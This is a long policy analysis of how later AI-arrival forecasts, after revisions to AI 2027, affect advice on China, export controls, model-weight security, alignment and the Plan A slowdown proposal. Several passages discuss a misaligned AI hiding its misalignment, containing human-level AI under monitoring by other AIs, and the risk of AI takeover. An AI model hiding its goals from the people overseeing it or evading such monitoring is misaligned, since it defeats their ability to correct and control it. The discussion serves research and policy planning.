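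Other outlets altered the story slightly as they repeated it. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) introduced it on 7 January as a leading doomsayer's rethink of the timeline for humanity's end. TechCentral.ie changed the date of possible extinction from mid-2030 to the mid-2030s. The Hungarian site Qubit ran the headline *Nem fejlődik elég gyorsan az AI, halasztani kell a világvégét* ("AI is not developing fast enough, the end of the world must be postponed"). Qubit also wrote that AI would be able to develop itself in the early 2030s at the earliest, but that was the model's central estimate, with a large chance of an earlier date.

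These headlines contain no advice for governments, but "postponed" and "buying time" both suggest that readers can relax for now. Qubit said outright that superintelligence no longer looked as frightening as it once had, partly because AI researchers in a 2024 study gave only a 5% chance that AI would turn against humanity. That figure is unrelated to the revised dates, and few people would find a 5% chance of that reassuring. TechCentral.ie usefully noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had set an internal target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which the revised forecast had not changed.

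### The authors' corrections

In January, the AI Futures Project responded with a list of what it considered substantial errors, sorted into three kinds. It named articles in the Guardian, the Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror, and also faulted the Washington Post.

First, the Guardian, Inc and the Mirror had implied that the authors were once confident of a milestone in 2027. Second, every paper except Inc had compared the old mode with a different kind of figure, the new model's output with every input at its median. The Post had also compared it with Kokotajlo's new medians. Third, the same four papers had mistaken the dates on the new model's website for Kokotajlo's view. The site opened with the inputs of Lifland, who has later dates. A note in the top left corner said whose inputs they were, but the team has since made Kokotajlo's the default.

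These mistakes made the delay look much larger than it was:

| Comparison | Before | January 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, according to Inc | April 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |
| Autonomous coding, according to TechCentral.ie | 2027 | Early 2030s | About 4 years |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | 3.5 years |

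Comparing a mode with a median can make a forecast look delayed when it hasn't changed. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an April 2025 response from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reproduced forecasts from two public prediction platforms, Metaculus and Manifold. Both forecasts peaked around the end of 2027 and had a median in 2031. A journalist who treated the peak and the median of either chart as an old and a new forecast could have reported that forecasters had pushed AGI back by more than three years.

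The authors wrote to the contact address of each publication. Only one answered, and it denied that anything in its article was wrong.

The AI Futures Project said that its policy advice was still to prepare for superintelligence to come soon, because it might and nobody could confidently name the year. That advice fits almost any median forecast, including both the old and the new ones, so it doesn't help an official decide how much to spend or what to do first. The project added that takeoff is at least as important to forecast as the arrival date and gets far less attention, and that its post concentrated on dates only because the articles had. This is probably the most useful point in the exchange for an official, because the headlines covered when the automation of research might begin but not how many months a government would have once it did.

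### What the title promised

The corrections are accurate, but the authors had made the mistakes easy to make. They admit that the second was "tricky" to avoid because they had not reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently. In the first week of January, a reader who wanted to compare median with median or mode with mode had to search for the numbers. Most readers will also take a large "2027" at the top of a document as its prediction, regardless of any footnote about modes.

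The team had already disclosed its real view. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post of April 2025, is subtitled "Or maybe 2028". It asks whether the team really expects things to move this fast and answers "sort of no". It gives Kokotajlo's median as 2028 and says that the team kept 2027 partly because changing it "would be annoying". Anyone who had read the post could not claim in November to have been deceived. But it appeared on Scott Alexander's blog, and an adviser who opened only the scenario would have had to find the caveat in the first footnote. MIRI wished at the time that the caveat were easier to see, and predicted that people would turn on the team if 2027 proved too early.

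The authors had considered calling the scenario *What Superintelligence Looks Like*, although the web address for that title also contained the year. Defenders of the final title think a vaguer name would have drawn less attention, and they may be right. The year helped bring the scenario to people in government, but as Krishnan's reaction shows, it also gave them a simple reason to dismiss it.

One of Zvi's readers made a more searching complaint. He or she respected the authors' honesty but noticed that every update moved the date later, from 2027 to 2028, 2029 and then 2030. A forecaster whose errors always run in one direction ought to have corrected for them. Zvi thought the authors had shown far more "epistemic responsibility" than is usual in debates about AI, though forecasters can be candid and still forecast badly.

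Some of the drift is automatic, because each year that passes without AGI rules out the earliest dates in a forecast and makes the median later. In the invented forecast, the median is in autumn 2029. If 2026 passes without AGI, it moves to spring 2030, even if the forecaster learns nothing else. But that is a shift of about five months in a year, and Kokotajlo's median moved by two and a half years in nine months, so most of his revision needs another explanation. The reader's sequence also leaves out his earlier revisions. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2030 by the end of 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022, so until then he had mostly been moving it earlier.

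Another reader answered the complaint by saying that moving the mode by a few years did not change the message of *AI 2027*. The median had moved, not the mode. Even people who followed the authors closely and wanted to defend them confused the two.

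## If AI arrives in the 2030s: conclusions about China, chips and theft

Marcus calls for reconsidering policy but doesn't say which policies depend on the date. One way to find out is to change one quantity at a time and see whether a given piece of advice reverses, becomes less urgent or stays the same. For advice about China, the three quantities that matter most are the date when AI takes over AI research, the length of the takeoff that follows, and the rival's lag behind the leader in months.

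The arrival date, takeoff speed and lag are linked. A later date probably brings a slower takeoff, and it may also change the lag. Changing them separately shows which of them a piece of advice depends on, but it doesn't predict the future.

### What a four-month lead is worth

If a rival is four months behind, the leader's advantage is the progress it made in the last four months. Without AI's help, that is four months of ordinary progress. If AI makes researchers' progress 1.7 times as fast, it is 4 × 1.7 = 6.8 months of ordinary progress.

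The multipliers in *AI 2027* need converting first, because they cover only the algorithmic half of progress. When algorithms improve *m* times as fast and compute grows at its usual rate, AI as a whole improves (*m* + 1)/2 times as fast. A rough calculation then gives:

| Situation | Speed-up of AI progress | Ordinary progress in a four-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 1 | 4 months |
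| Modest help | 1.7 | 6.8 months |
| August 2027 in the story (*m* = 25) | 13 | more than 4 years |
| September 2027 in the story (*m* = 50) | 25.5 | 8.5 years |

The last two rows assume the speed-up stayed constant for all four months. In the story it was still rising, which roughly halves the September figure. A four-month lead is still worth many times more during a fast takeoff than before it. It is worth as much in 2035 as in 2027 if AI speeds up research equally in both years.

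A lag can also be longer than it looks. In August 2027 DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain, which at OpenBrain's pace is 50 months of ordinary algorithmic progress. DeepCent's multiplier is only 10, so at its own pace it would need five months to reach OpenBrain's current position. With as much compute as OpenBrain, DeepCent could speed up along the same path and stay two months behind, but it has less and so falls further back.

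A faster takeoff also makes a small lead more valuable and more dangerous to hold. If takeoff lasts nine months, a leader with a four-month lead has superintelligence when its rival is five months into its own takeoff. If takeoff lasts five years, the rival is 56 months into a 60-month process when the leader finishes, and has nearly the same technology. Scott Alexander pointed out in Astral Codex Ten that a country about to lose by three months might consider drastic action, such as strikes on the other side's data centres, though it might also agree to a deal.

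### Who leads, and for how long

Estimates of the real lag differ. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months for leading Chinese models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

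Those British figures compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Epoch AI made the same comparison and found an average gap of four months since January 2026. Chris McGuire, writing in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), judged that Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released in July 2026, was probably both the best open-weight model and the best Chinese one. The gap between open-weight and closed models is therefore a fair guide to China's position.

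Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, by contrast, called the gap "effectively closed". According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026), the best American model led by only 2.7% in March. But even a small difference in score may take months to make up. Scores also depend heavily on the test. Kimi K3 topped a popular coding leaderboard within hours of its release. But when the British and American institutes tested its ability to exploit flaws in a web browser's code, it scored 32.2%, compared with 76.2% for the leading American models, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports. It took full control of the target in none of the 41 cases, while the American models did so in 20.

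A reasonable estimate for mid-2026 is that Chinese models trail American ones by four to eight months, close to the six months that *AI 2027* predicted. The true lag may be longer because these comparisons cover only released models. DeepSeek released R1 a month after OpenAI released o1, but according to *AI 2027*, OpenAI had probably had something as good as R1 for several months by then.

The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that the United States will stay ahead because it has more compute. It estimates that in 2024 the country had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15% and everyone else 10%, and it expects little change through 2027. But several companies share each country's chips. Google had about 15% of the world total, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. The paper assumes that China will pool its chips in one national project with 10% of the world's compute,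 while the largest American project will have 15–20%. America's five-to-one advantage would then shrink to at most two to one between the leading projects, which is why the paper expects a lead of only three to six months.

AI 2027 argued that Chinese talent was unlikely to make up for the American advantage in compute, even if China had two to four times as many good researchers. Its takeoff forecast implied that a thousand times as much talent makes progress only 25 times faster, and on that scale a fourfold advantage "barely even registers". But if each doubling of talent brings the same proportional gain, the same figures imply that a fourfold advantage would make algorithmic progress up to 1.9 times faster, a gain about as large as the compute advantage the scenario gave the leading American project. (The true gain would be smaller, because the thousandfold increase reflects better researchers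 as well as more of them.) AI 2027's stronger argument is that algorithmic ideas leak so quickly between companies and countries that neither side can keep a large lead in them.

The AI Futures Project limits this case to an early date. It agrees that "China will be in a strong position" if the intelligence explosion comes only in the 2030s. Its argument about electricity has the same limit. China has a big advantage in power, but the project thought American companies could find enough for their chips through 2028. It also expected that, with weak enforcement of export controls, China would make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s.

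*A 2032 Takeoff Story* (romeo, 2025), written later by AI 2027 co-author Romeo Dean, describes such a world in more detail. In it, China mass-produces chips in 2031 with its own extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the technique for printing the finest circuits. Today only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. In six years China narrows the Western lead in quality-adjusted chip output from tenfold to twofold, and at that rate it would overtake in about two and a half more years. China also has five times as much energy as the United States by about 2030, while American companies struggle to buy gas turbines and solar panels and build most of their new data centres abroad.

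By 2034 in this story, an American company pays $2,500 for computing power equal to one H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023, and a Chinese company pays $500. American companies still spend two to three times as much on chips, but at those prices Chinese companies get 1.7 to 2.5 times as much computing power each year. Dean writes that China has taken the lead in chip production, but his growth rates give something closer to a tie, because Chinese output starts at half of Western output in 2031 and grows eightfold while Western output grows fourfold.

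Dean wrote the scenario in three days and called it not very well researched. After talking to experts, he moved his expected date for Chinese lithography later, so the scenario's pace went from his median to roughly his 30th percentile. Both forecasts come from the same small group, so their agreement is weak evidence. Still, the direction of the argument is sound, because China's obstacle is a lack of machines and experience, and it can acquire more of both in ten years than in two.

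His story also separates the effect of takeoff speed from that of the date, because AI takes over coding in January 2033 in both of its branches. In the fast-takeoff branch, an American company wins because it starts with more compute and has superintelligence before China can build more. In the slow branch, China has time to outproduce the United States in chips and robots, and reaches superintelligence in 2035, four months before the Americans. romeo says he paired the outcomes this way because a fast takeoff favors whoever starts with the most compute and a slow one favors whoever can make more.

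A later arrival date makes an American lead less certain, though it does not by itself make that lead less valuable. If takeoff is both late and slow, the United States might be the one catching up, and advice that assumes the country is a few months ahead could reverse.

### The consolidation that had not happened

The same advice also has a weakness unrelated to dates. In "China Wakes Up", the mid-2026 chapter of *AI 2027*, the Chinese leader begins to nationalise AI research. Companies start sharing what they know with DeepCent, and the state builds it an enormous data centre beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. This collective soon has almost half of China's AI compute and receives more than 80% of new chips.

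In August 2026 the authors compared the story with events and concluded that this had not happened. They said they were not experts on China but would probably have heard if the government had merged the country's AI projects and made acquiring compute a high priority. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, also describes several organisations competing near the frontier in both the United States and China.

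The authors thought that two other predictions in the chapter had held up: China's share of world compute was still plausibly about 12%, and its lag was near the predicted six months. Together, these are awkward for *Why America Wins*, which predicted a short lag on the assumption that China would pool its chips. Without pooling, each Chinese company has only a small fraction of the leading American company's compute, so *Why America Wins* should have predicted a longer lag.

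One possible explanation is that Chinese companies, which publish their models and many of their methods, already share much of what a national project would have made them share. Another is that ideas leak from American companies even faster than the authors thought. In either case, compute matters less for keeping up than they claimed, at least while people still do most of the research. Or the lag may be longer than most tests indicate, as Kimi K3's results on cyberattacks suggest. The authors leaned toward this last explanation in August. They noted that a four-month gap would imply a Chinese model about as good as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and they didn't believe such a model existed.

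Whichever explanation is right, the case for concentrating American compute in one company is weaker. In the story, White House officials plan to take data centres from the trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain if China threatens to catch up, which would raise OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20% to 50%. A single Chinese project with 10% of the world's compute is a reason to consider that plan, but a dozen competing companies splitting the same chips are a much weaker one. This is true whether AI takes over research in 2027 or 2035, and whether takeoff then lasts months or years. Beijing has not merged its companies, but it still could, and it would have more time to do so if AI arrives later. American officials should wait for signs of a merger before adopting the plan.

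### Export controls, early and late

The most advanced chips come from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which depends on machines from the United States and its allies. Since 2022 the US government has used this dependence to stop TSMC from selling advanced chips to China. Chinese companies have got around the ban with smuggling and legal loopholes, but the AI Futures Project estimates that the ban still makes their compute about 60% more expensive. Anthropic, which has an interest in the policy because it competes with Chinese companies, also credits export controls, along with American and allied innovation, for democracies' lead in compute. It concedes that Chinese models are not far behind despite the controls.

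The AI 2027 team considers better enforcement the most important thing the United States could do to stay ahead, although it would prefer both countries to stop racing. The team expected that under weak enforcement America would have a slight lead in 2027 that shrank almost to nothing by 2030, and that under strong enforcement it would keep a large lead until 2035 or later. The agency responsible had a budget of only $200 million. One think tank had proposed spending another $57 million, including $12 million for a register of AI chips and random inspections.

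The argument against export controls is that they give China a reason to build its own chip industry. A Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's best chips buys worse domestic ones instead, and its orders pay for Chinese factories to improve. If so, controls would hold China back at first and help it later, so whether they work would depend on when AI arrives.

These invented figures illustrate how the effect could reverse. Without controls, America starts with 2.5 times China's compute, and China's compute grows 10% faster than America's each year. Controls on chips raise America's starting advantage to five times, but China's compute then grows 30% faster. If the controls also cover the machines that make chips, it grows only 15% faster.

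| Years from now | No controls | Controls on chips | Controls on chips and machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

Each number is America's compute as a multiple of China's. Controls on chips alone help if AI takes over research within about four years, but backfire if it takes longer. Controls that also cover chipmaking machines remain useful for more than 15 years.

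Whether the controls backfire depends on how much of China's extra growth they cause. If China would have built its own industry just as fast without them, they can't backfire. Most of the effort would probably have happened anyway. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes how China's own policies are steadily pushing foreign suppliers out of its market. In romeo's story, too, the turning point is a decision by the Chinese government, which makes companies use domestic chips in 2025, discovers how bad they are, and triples its spending on the chip industry to $120 billion a year. But Beijing made such choices after years of American restrictions, and nobody can observe what it would have done without them.

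Controls may speed up Chinese investment, but the AI Futures Project thinks that strong enforcement, extended to machines and components, could delay China's independence in chips from the early to the late 2030s. Money alone can't quickly replace ASML's machines, and Dean estimates that China's lithography was about 15 years behind ASML's in 2023. Restricting machines makes it harder for China to supply the substitutes that chip restrictions create demand for. The restrictions on machines matter more if AI takes over research in the 2030s. If that happens in 2027, only the restrictions on chips matter, because no new Chinese factory could be ready in time.

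A fast takeoff strengthens the case for chip export controls at any date, because whoever has the most chips when it begins keeps most of that advantage until it ends. In a slow takeoff, China has time to respond by building more chips of its own. Controls are also less urgent if China is far behind. If it is only a month behind, one large shipment of smuggled chips could put it in the lead. Even if superintelligence never comes, there is a case for controls because China could use advanced chips for narrower military AI.

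China's possible responses also change with the date. In *AI 2027*, TSMC's factories in Taiwan make more than 80% of American AI chips, and Chinese hawks urge action against the island. In Dean's slow branch, China blockades Taiwan in 2034, but this cuts the American supply of new chips by only 40% because much of the production has moved to the United States. Moving factories takes years, so it is a more practical precaution if AI arrives later.

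### Why it takes years to protect model weights

Weights are the part of an AI model most worth stealing. RAND, an American research institute, calls them a developer's "crown jewels", because a thief who has them gets the benefit of all the data, research and compute that went into training. RAND defines five levels of security by the kind of attack that each should withstand:

| Level | Attacker | Budget and effort |
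|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 and several days |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | $10,000 and several weeks |
| 3 | Major criminal groups and disgruntled employees | $1 million, about 10 experts and several months |
| 4 | Intelligence agencies in their routine operations | $10 million, about 100 people and a year |
| 5 | The most capable states, with the theft as a top priority | $1 billion, about 1,000 people and several years |

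Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, adapted these levels to the theft of weights. A company reaches a level if it is 95% likely to stop the matching attacker from stealing its best model within two months. He put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 in late 2024 and thought Google might be at level 3. In August 2026 the authors doubted that either OpenAI or Anthropic had reached level 3 overall, because neither was secure against current AI agents. They added that the weights might be better protected.

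The first obstacle is the number of people with access to model weights. Dean assumed that about 1,000 employees at the leading companies worked with them every day, and any of them could become a spy or a victim of blackmail. A company can reduce that number, but its research slows down when staff have to ask for permission to use a model. Companies that compete on speed have little reason to accept this until a theft would clearly harm them more than the delay.

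The other difficulty is securing the data centres. The simplest defence is to close every fast connection to the outside, so that copying a file of several terabytes would take months. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain closes most of these connections after China steals Agent-2. But data centres that train a model together have to exchange its weights constantly, so the links between them stay open, with extra encryption and monitoring. Even then, OpenBrain cannot guarantee it would withstand a level 5 attack.

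Dean estimated that going from level 3 to level 5 would take about 12 months, even if the government made it a top priority and AI helped. Security professionals he polled mostly agreed that it would take such an effort and more than six months. The Effective Altruism Forum post *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* gives a much longer estimate of up to five years of research and development.

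This advice benefits most from a later date. A five-year programme that began in 2026 would finish in 2031. If AI took over coding in March 2027, as in the story, the programme would be four years late, and even Dean's 12-month version would have had to start by the spring of 2026. If AI took over coding in 2032, both would be ready. Companies would still have reason to start now, because one that starts in 2030 would be no better protected in 2032 than one that started in 2025 would have been in 2027.

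Attackers can use the extra years too. A level 5 operation may take several years to prepare, and a spy hired today could hold a senior position by 2032. AI will also get better at hacking, so a company that reached level 5 in 2031 could fall below it again unless it kept improving its defenses. These risks leave less room for optimism about the extra years, though they don't weaken the case for starting early.

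The other two quantities change how much a theft is worth. A rival that copies the leader's best model gains the progress the leader has made since passing the rival's own best model. If the lag is six months, the rival gains six months of progress at the ordinary pace, but years' worth at the speed-ups in the table at the start. A small lag makes theft less valuable, because a rival gains little from a model only slightly better than its own. The thief also needs enough compute to use the stolen model. Six months after the theft in the story, DeepCent is still two months behind OpenBrain, mainly because it has half as much compute.

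Protecting the weights would also leave the algorithms exposed. RAND points out that algorithmic ideas, unlike weights, exist in documents, conversations and people's memories, so a company can't lock them in one place. Dean estimated that stealing the weights might require moving 2 terabytes in a month, while a kilobyte of text could hold the month's most valuable ideas. He called this a millionfold difference, but his figures imply a factor of two billion. A researcher could memorise a kilobyte of text and take it out of the company that way. Dean did not expect an American company to be able to stop a top-priority operation of that kind before 2028, even with AI watching its staff.

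Ideas also spread without theft. According to RAND, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued for five years, a rival could build today's best model with less than a hundredth of the compute. Even if good security stops China from copying a model on the day it is finished, China could still build an equivalent one over a slow takeoff.

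## If there is more time: conclusions about alignment, slowdown and government

When Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2027 to 2028 in early 2025, the *AI 2027* team considered setting the story about a year later. Kokotajlo wrote afterwards that they kept the original date partly to save work and partly because a later one would hardly have changed the story's implications. He added that they would have rewritten the story if the timelines model had convinced them that 2027 was no longer plausible.

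He was mostly right about a one-year delay. The same companies would probably still lead, with similar chips and security. The Oversight Committee would vote in October 2028, weeks before a presidential election, which would change the politics but not the choice the committee faces. A five-year delay would change much more. By October 2032, another president would be in office, China might be close to making its own advanced chips, and companies could have finished a long programme to protect their model weights. Some of the story's lessons would also change, though the one about alignment would change least.

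### Alignment work before and during takeoff

A five-year delay would give alignment researchers more time and more colleagues. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares what people can achieve if companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It estimates that the effective altruism movement, which supplies much of the alignment field's money and staff, has grown 10–25% a year. If alignment research grew at that rate, it would be 1.6 to 3 times as large after five years.

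That is a small gain compared with what happens during a fast takeoff. In the story, OpenBrain makes a year of algorithmic progress every week in September 2027. If trustworthy AI could speed up alignment research to the same rate, three extra months at that stage would equal 13 years of human work. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in a decade. He thinks a billion human-level AIs working at 100 times human speed might do it in a few years, provided they were honest.

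It is hard to establish that an AI is honest, because a misaligned AI that understands its situation may hide its misalignment until it no longer needs to. Kokotajlo expects developers to have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps to restart training with a different design. They can't do that work early, because the systems they would have to examine don't exist yet. A slower takeoff gives them more time once those systems exist. It also lets them monitor each new model with weaker ones they already trust, which Forethought expects to work less well when capabilities rise quickly.

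A later date could even make alignment harder. Today's models learn first from human writing, and Forethought suggests that the understanding of human values they gain from it may make them unusually safe. AI that arrives in 2035 might be built by a different method. In an August 2026 interview, Toby Ord told Wiblin that the readable reasoning of current models is an extraordinary safety advantage, and that research that trades it for more capability could be among the most harmful ever done. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain recovers by going back to models whose reasoning people can read, but after five more years of commercial pressure it might not have any.

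Forethought still expects a lower risk of AI takeover at later dates, because more people will be working on the problem, they will know more, and takeoff will probably be slower. If a takeoff in 2032 still lasted nine months, only the first two reasons would apply, and the most dangerous point would still be when AI takes over research.

### What a slowdown costs

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain can slow down only while it stays ahead of DeepCent. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) estimates that China is four to eight months behind but would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), so an American halt would slow China too.

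How much difference an extra year makes depends on the speed of takeoff. It would more than double the nine months available in the story but add only a fifth to a five-year takeoff, though governments would also need it less in the slower case.

The arrival date determines whether America has that year to spend. Forethought sees a substantial possibility that China will lead by 2035, and thinks the two countries are about equally likely to lead by 2045. A country that is behind has no lead to lose by slowing down, but its slowdown doesn't restrain the leader. So if AI arrives later, it will be riskier for America to slow down alone.

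More time makes an agreed slowdown easier, because it depends on inspections rather than on one side having a lead. In the story, a deal fails because neither side trusts the methods for verifying it. Five more years would let both governments test those methods and fix their faults. This is the clearest case in which Kokotajlo's remark does not hold for a longer delay. The lesson that only a leader can safely slow down would still apply to a country acting alone, but countries might by then be able to slow down together.

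### Who ends up in control

Even the hopeful ending of *AI 2027* leaves 10 to 20 people in control of superintelligence, because OpenBrain's internal AI is far better than anything other companies, courts or voters can use. Five more years of ordinary progress would not close that gap if takeoff still lasted nine months. Ministries and newspapers would have time to get used to today's kind of AI, but the leading company would still outpace them within a year. In a slow takeoff, competitors would probably have comparable systems before the leader could do much with its own.

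The years before takeoff would still help if legislatures used them to decide who may give orders to such systems, who audits the company and how to protect whistleblowers. Public pressure for such laws might also grow. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord suggests that AI may have pushed unemployment above 10% by 2035, and that voters may then accept regulation that looks impossible today. Kokotajlo worries that job losses could instead weaken public pressure, since people who no longer work have less economic power and governments have less reason to listen to them. Much may depend on whether the laws come before or after most of the job losses.

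Forethought also tried to quantify this. Assuming humanity avoids an AI takeover, it estimated that the future would be 30–50% more valuable if AI research is automated by 2035 than if it is by 2027, mainly because extreme concentration of power is less likely. But it also rated 2035 as 55–90% better than 2045, mainly because authoritarian governments such as China's would have more influence by 2045. These figures are judgements from what Forethought calls a rough research note. They also combine a later date with a slower takeoff, so they don't show the effect of a later date alone.

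### Acting without knowing the date

Helen Toner (2025), a former member of OpenAI's board, recalls in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* that people used to disagree about whether to prepare for advanced AI at all. One side thought it might arrive within a couple of decades and wanted to start preparing, while the other thought it would not and considered preparation a waste of time. Toner thinks that debate was sensible. But by 2025 many of the sceptics expected human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, which had once counted as a short timeline. Even if they were right, work that takes a decade needed to begin soon.

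Ord advises planning for a wide range of dates instead of choosing one. His median for transformative AI, roughly AI that could take over the world and that doubles the pace of science, is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years. He warns officials against using this uncertainty to pick whichever date suits them. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year cannot plan as if it won't. Officials also cannot wait for the experts to agree, because the experts probably won't agree until transformative AI is already arriving, and by then only crude measures will be left.

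The case for concentrating on early dates is that the world is least prepared for them. Few people are working on the problem now, so each can make more difference. The case for later dates is that some projects take years to produce results, such as founding a research field, training officials or writing a book. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have an effect. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so the risk of being too late reduces the book's expected value by only a fifth.

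The discount is much larger under Kokotajlo's forecast. Ord reported in March 2026 that Kokotajlo gave TED-AI a 28% chance of arriving during the current presidential term and a 35% chance of arriving during the next. A three-year project started in early 2026 would therefore have a 72% chance of finishing before TED-AI arrives, and a seven-year project would have a 37% chance. The seven-year project would still be the better choice if it achieved more than twice as much as the three-year one. A shift of a few years in the median changes how much to invest in slow projects but does not rule them out.

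Forethought adds that people should weight the probability of each date by how much they could achieve if it came true. It values a future that begins in 2035 at up to 1.5 times one that begins in 2027, so someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the later case would need to cut it by up to 1.5 points in the earlier one to do as much good. If they also thought the earlier date half as likely, they would need to cut it by up to three points. Forethought expects experienced researchers and policymakers to be able to cut the risk by 1.5 times as much in the earlier case, because they can start immediately. It expects donors to do more good at later dates, when there will be more to fund.

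Ord fears that specialists in AI risk may already be betting on an early date, though he thinks governments do too little to prepare for one. A reply to his essay on the Effective Altruism Forum defends the specialists, arguing that work aimed at early dates usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late dates is less often useful if AI comes early. This seems right for monitoring tools and security, but less convincing for political promises tied to a particular year, since advocates who warn about 2027 may find fewer listeners in 2032.

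Rules made too early also cause problems. Nine years before Ord wrote his essay, the type of model behind today's chatbots did not exist, so a detailed law from that time would have regulated the wrong technology. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expected powerful AI during the current presidential term, but in *Import AI 405* (Clark, 2025) he worried about policies that make sense only if AI arrives soon. Until then, he had supported measures that help whether or not it does, such as independent testing of AI systems and closer monitoring of the economy. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, likewise recommend that governments avoid overregulating in the short term and build the capacity to regulate well if the need becomes clear.

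That would be good advice in a slow takeoff, but in a nine-month takeoff the need may become clear only when there is too little time left to meet it. Governments could agree in advance how they will respond to specific events. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) would welcome such a commitment, but doubts in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026) that anyone would keep it, because developers have passed many supposed red lines with almost no discussion.

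Mowshowitz later proposed that a good plan must be workable if the crucial events happen in 2027 and have a fallback if they take longer. A security programme that delivers nothing for five years would be too late for 2027, while emergency powers that expire in 2028 could lapse before they were needed. Auditors inside AI companies meet both requirements, since they would be useful within months and would get better with practice.

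A plan can pass the test and still be insufficient. Mowshowitz also wrote that he had seen no plan that could make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027. If he is right, preparing for an early date has to include some way of delaying superintelligence.

### AI 2040: Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, recommends such a delay but does not predict it. In its scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing, but the United States and China delay it to 2040. Its authors spent most of the previous year working on it, and for much of that time their median forecasts for AGI were in 2030 or later.

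Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the text, describes the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The plan assumes that the American government makes only good decisions, while China and everyone else follow their own interests and cheat when it benefits them. In the late 2020s, the President concludes that America can't slow down alone and offers China a joint system of control. The two countries take over the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move almost all of them to data centres that both sides can inspect. The plan estimates that inspectors would find 98.5% of the chips.

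Companies can then keep training AI up to a limit, which both countries raise together from the early 2030s. They publish their research, so outsiders can check it and no company gains much by racing ahead. In the mid-2030s, development pauses at about the level of the best human experts. The companies do not need to trust these systems completely, because they keep them in sealed data centres where people and other AIs watch everything the systems do. Millions or billions of these AIs then work on alignment.

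By around 2040, if everyone is confident that the AIs are aligned, governments give them control over the most dangerous decisions, such as the use of nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows. Alexander describes about ten years of alignment work during the pause, but the story's dates leave only about five. He adds that if the AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure about superintelligence, people should give them that time.

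The plan is meant to slow the step from human-level AI to superintelligence, but people would hardly experience this as a slowdown. In the plan, the economy roughly doubles each year in the mid-2030s, only 8% of Americans are still in paid work, and governments share out the gains as a citizen's dividend.

They chose a delay of about a decade because they expect the agreement to decay. Alexander points out that the START treaties on nuclear arms lasted a few decades and the nuclear deal with Iran barely two years. A country that had hidden 1.5% of its chips might also reach superintelligence in secret in somewhat more than ten years, and better algorithms would gradually let people train dangerous AI on ordinary equipment. One author, replying to *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, put the chance that a secret project reaches TED-AI undetected before 2040 at about 10%, and the chance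 that the agreement dissolves or badly degrades by then at about 50%.

A breakdown could leave the world worse off than before, because both countries would have far more chips and takeoff would be faster. The proposal would therefore make each side able to destroy the other's new computing power. For example, America might build its new data centres in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's without attacking its homeland. The idea is ingenious, but it would require a lot of two governments that distrust each other.

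### Which steps need a head start

Plan A needs several kinds of preparation, and some take much longer than others:

| Step | What it needs | When it could be ready |
|---|---|---|
| Control the supply of new chips | Inspectors at a few designers and factories | Soon, since similar controls already exist |
| Find existing chips | Sales records and inspections | Soon, but harder as hidden stocks grow |
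| Monitor what data centres are doing | New hardware that a state can't tamper with | After one to two years of development |
| Contain human-level AI | Sealed data centres and monitoring by other AIs | Before the pause in the mid-2030s |
| Align AI well enough to hand over power | Years of research by human-level AI | Around 2040, if the research succeeds |

Monitoring is the step that benefits most from an early start. According to the AI Futures Project, countries that had to make a deal without monitoring in place might need to shut down most of their chips until they could check one another's data centres. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union proved they were scrapping bombers by sawing them in half in view of the other side's spy planes. He says people think of such methods only after working on a problem for a long time.

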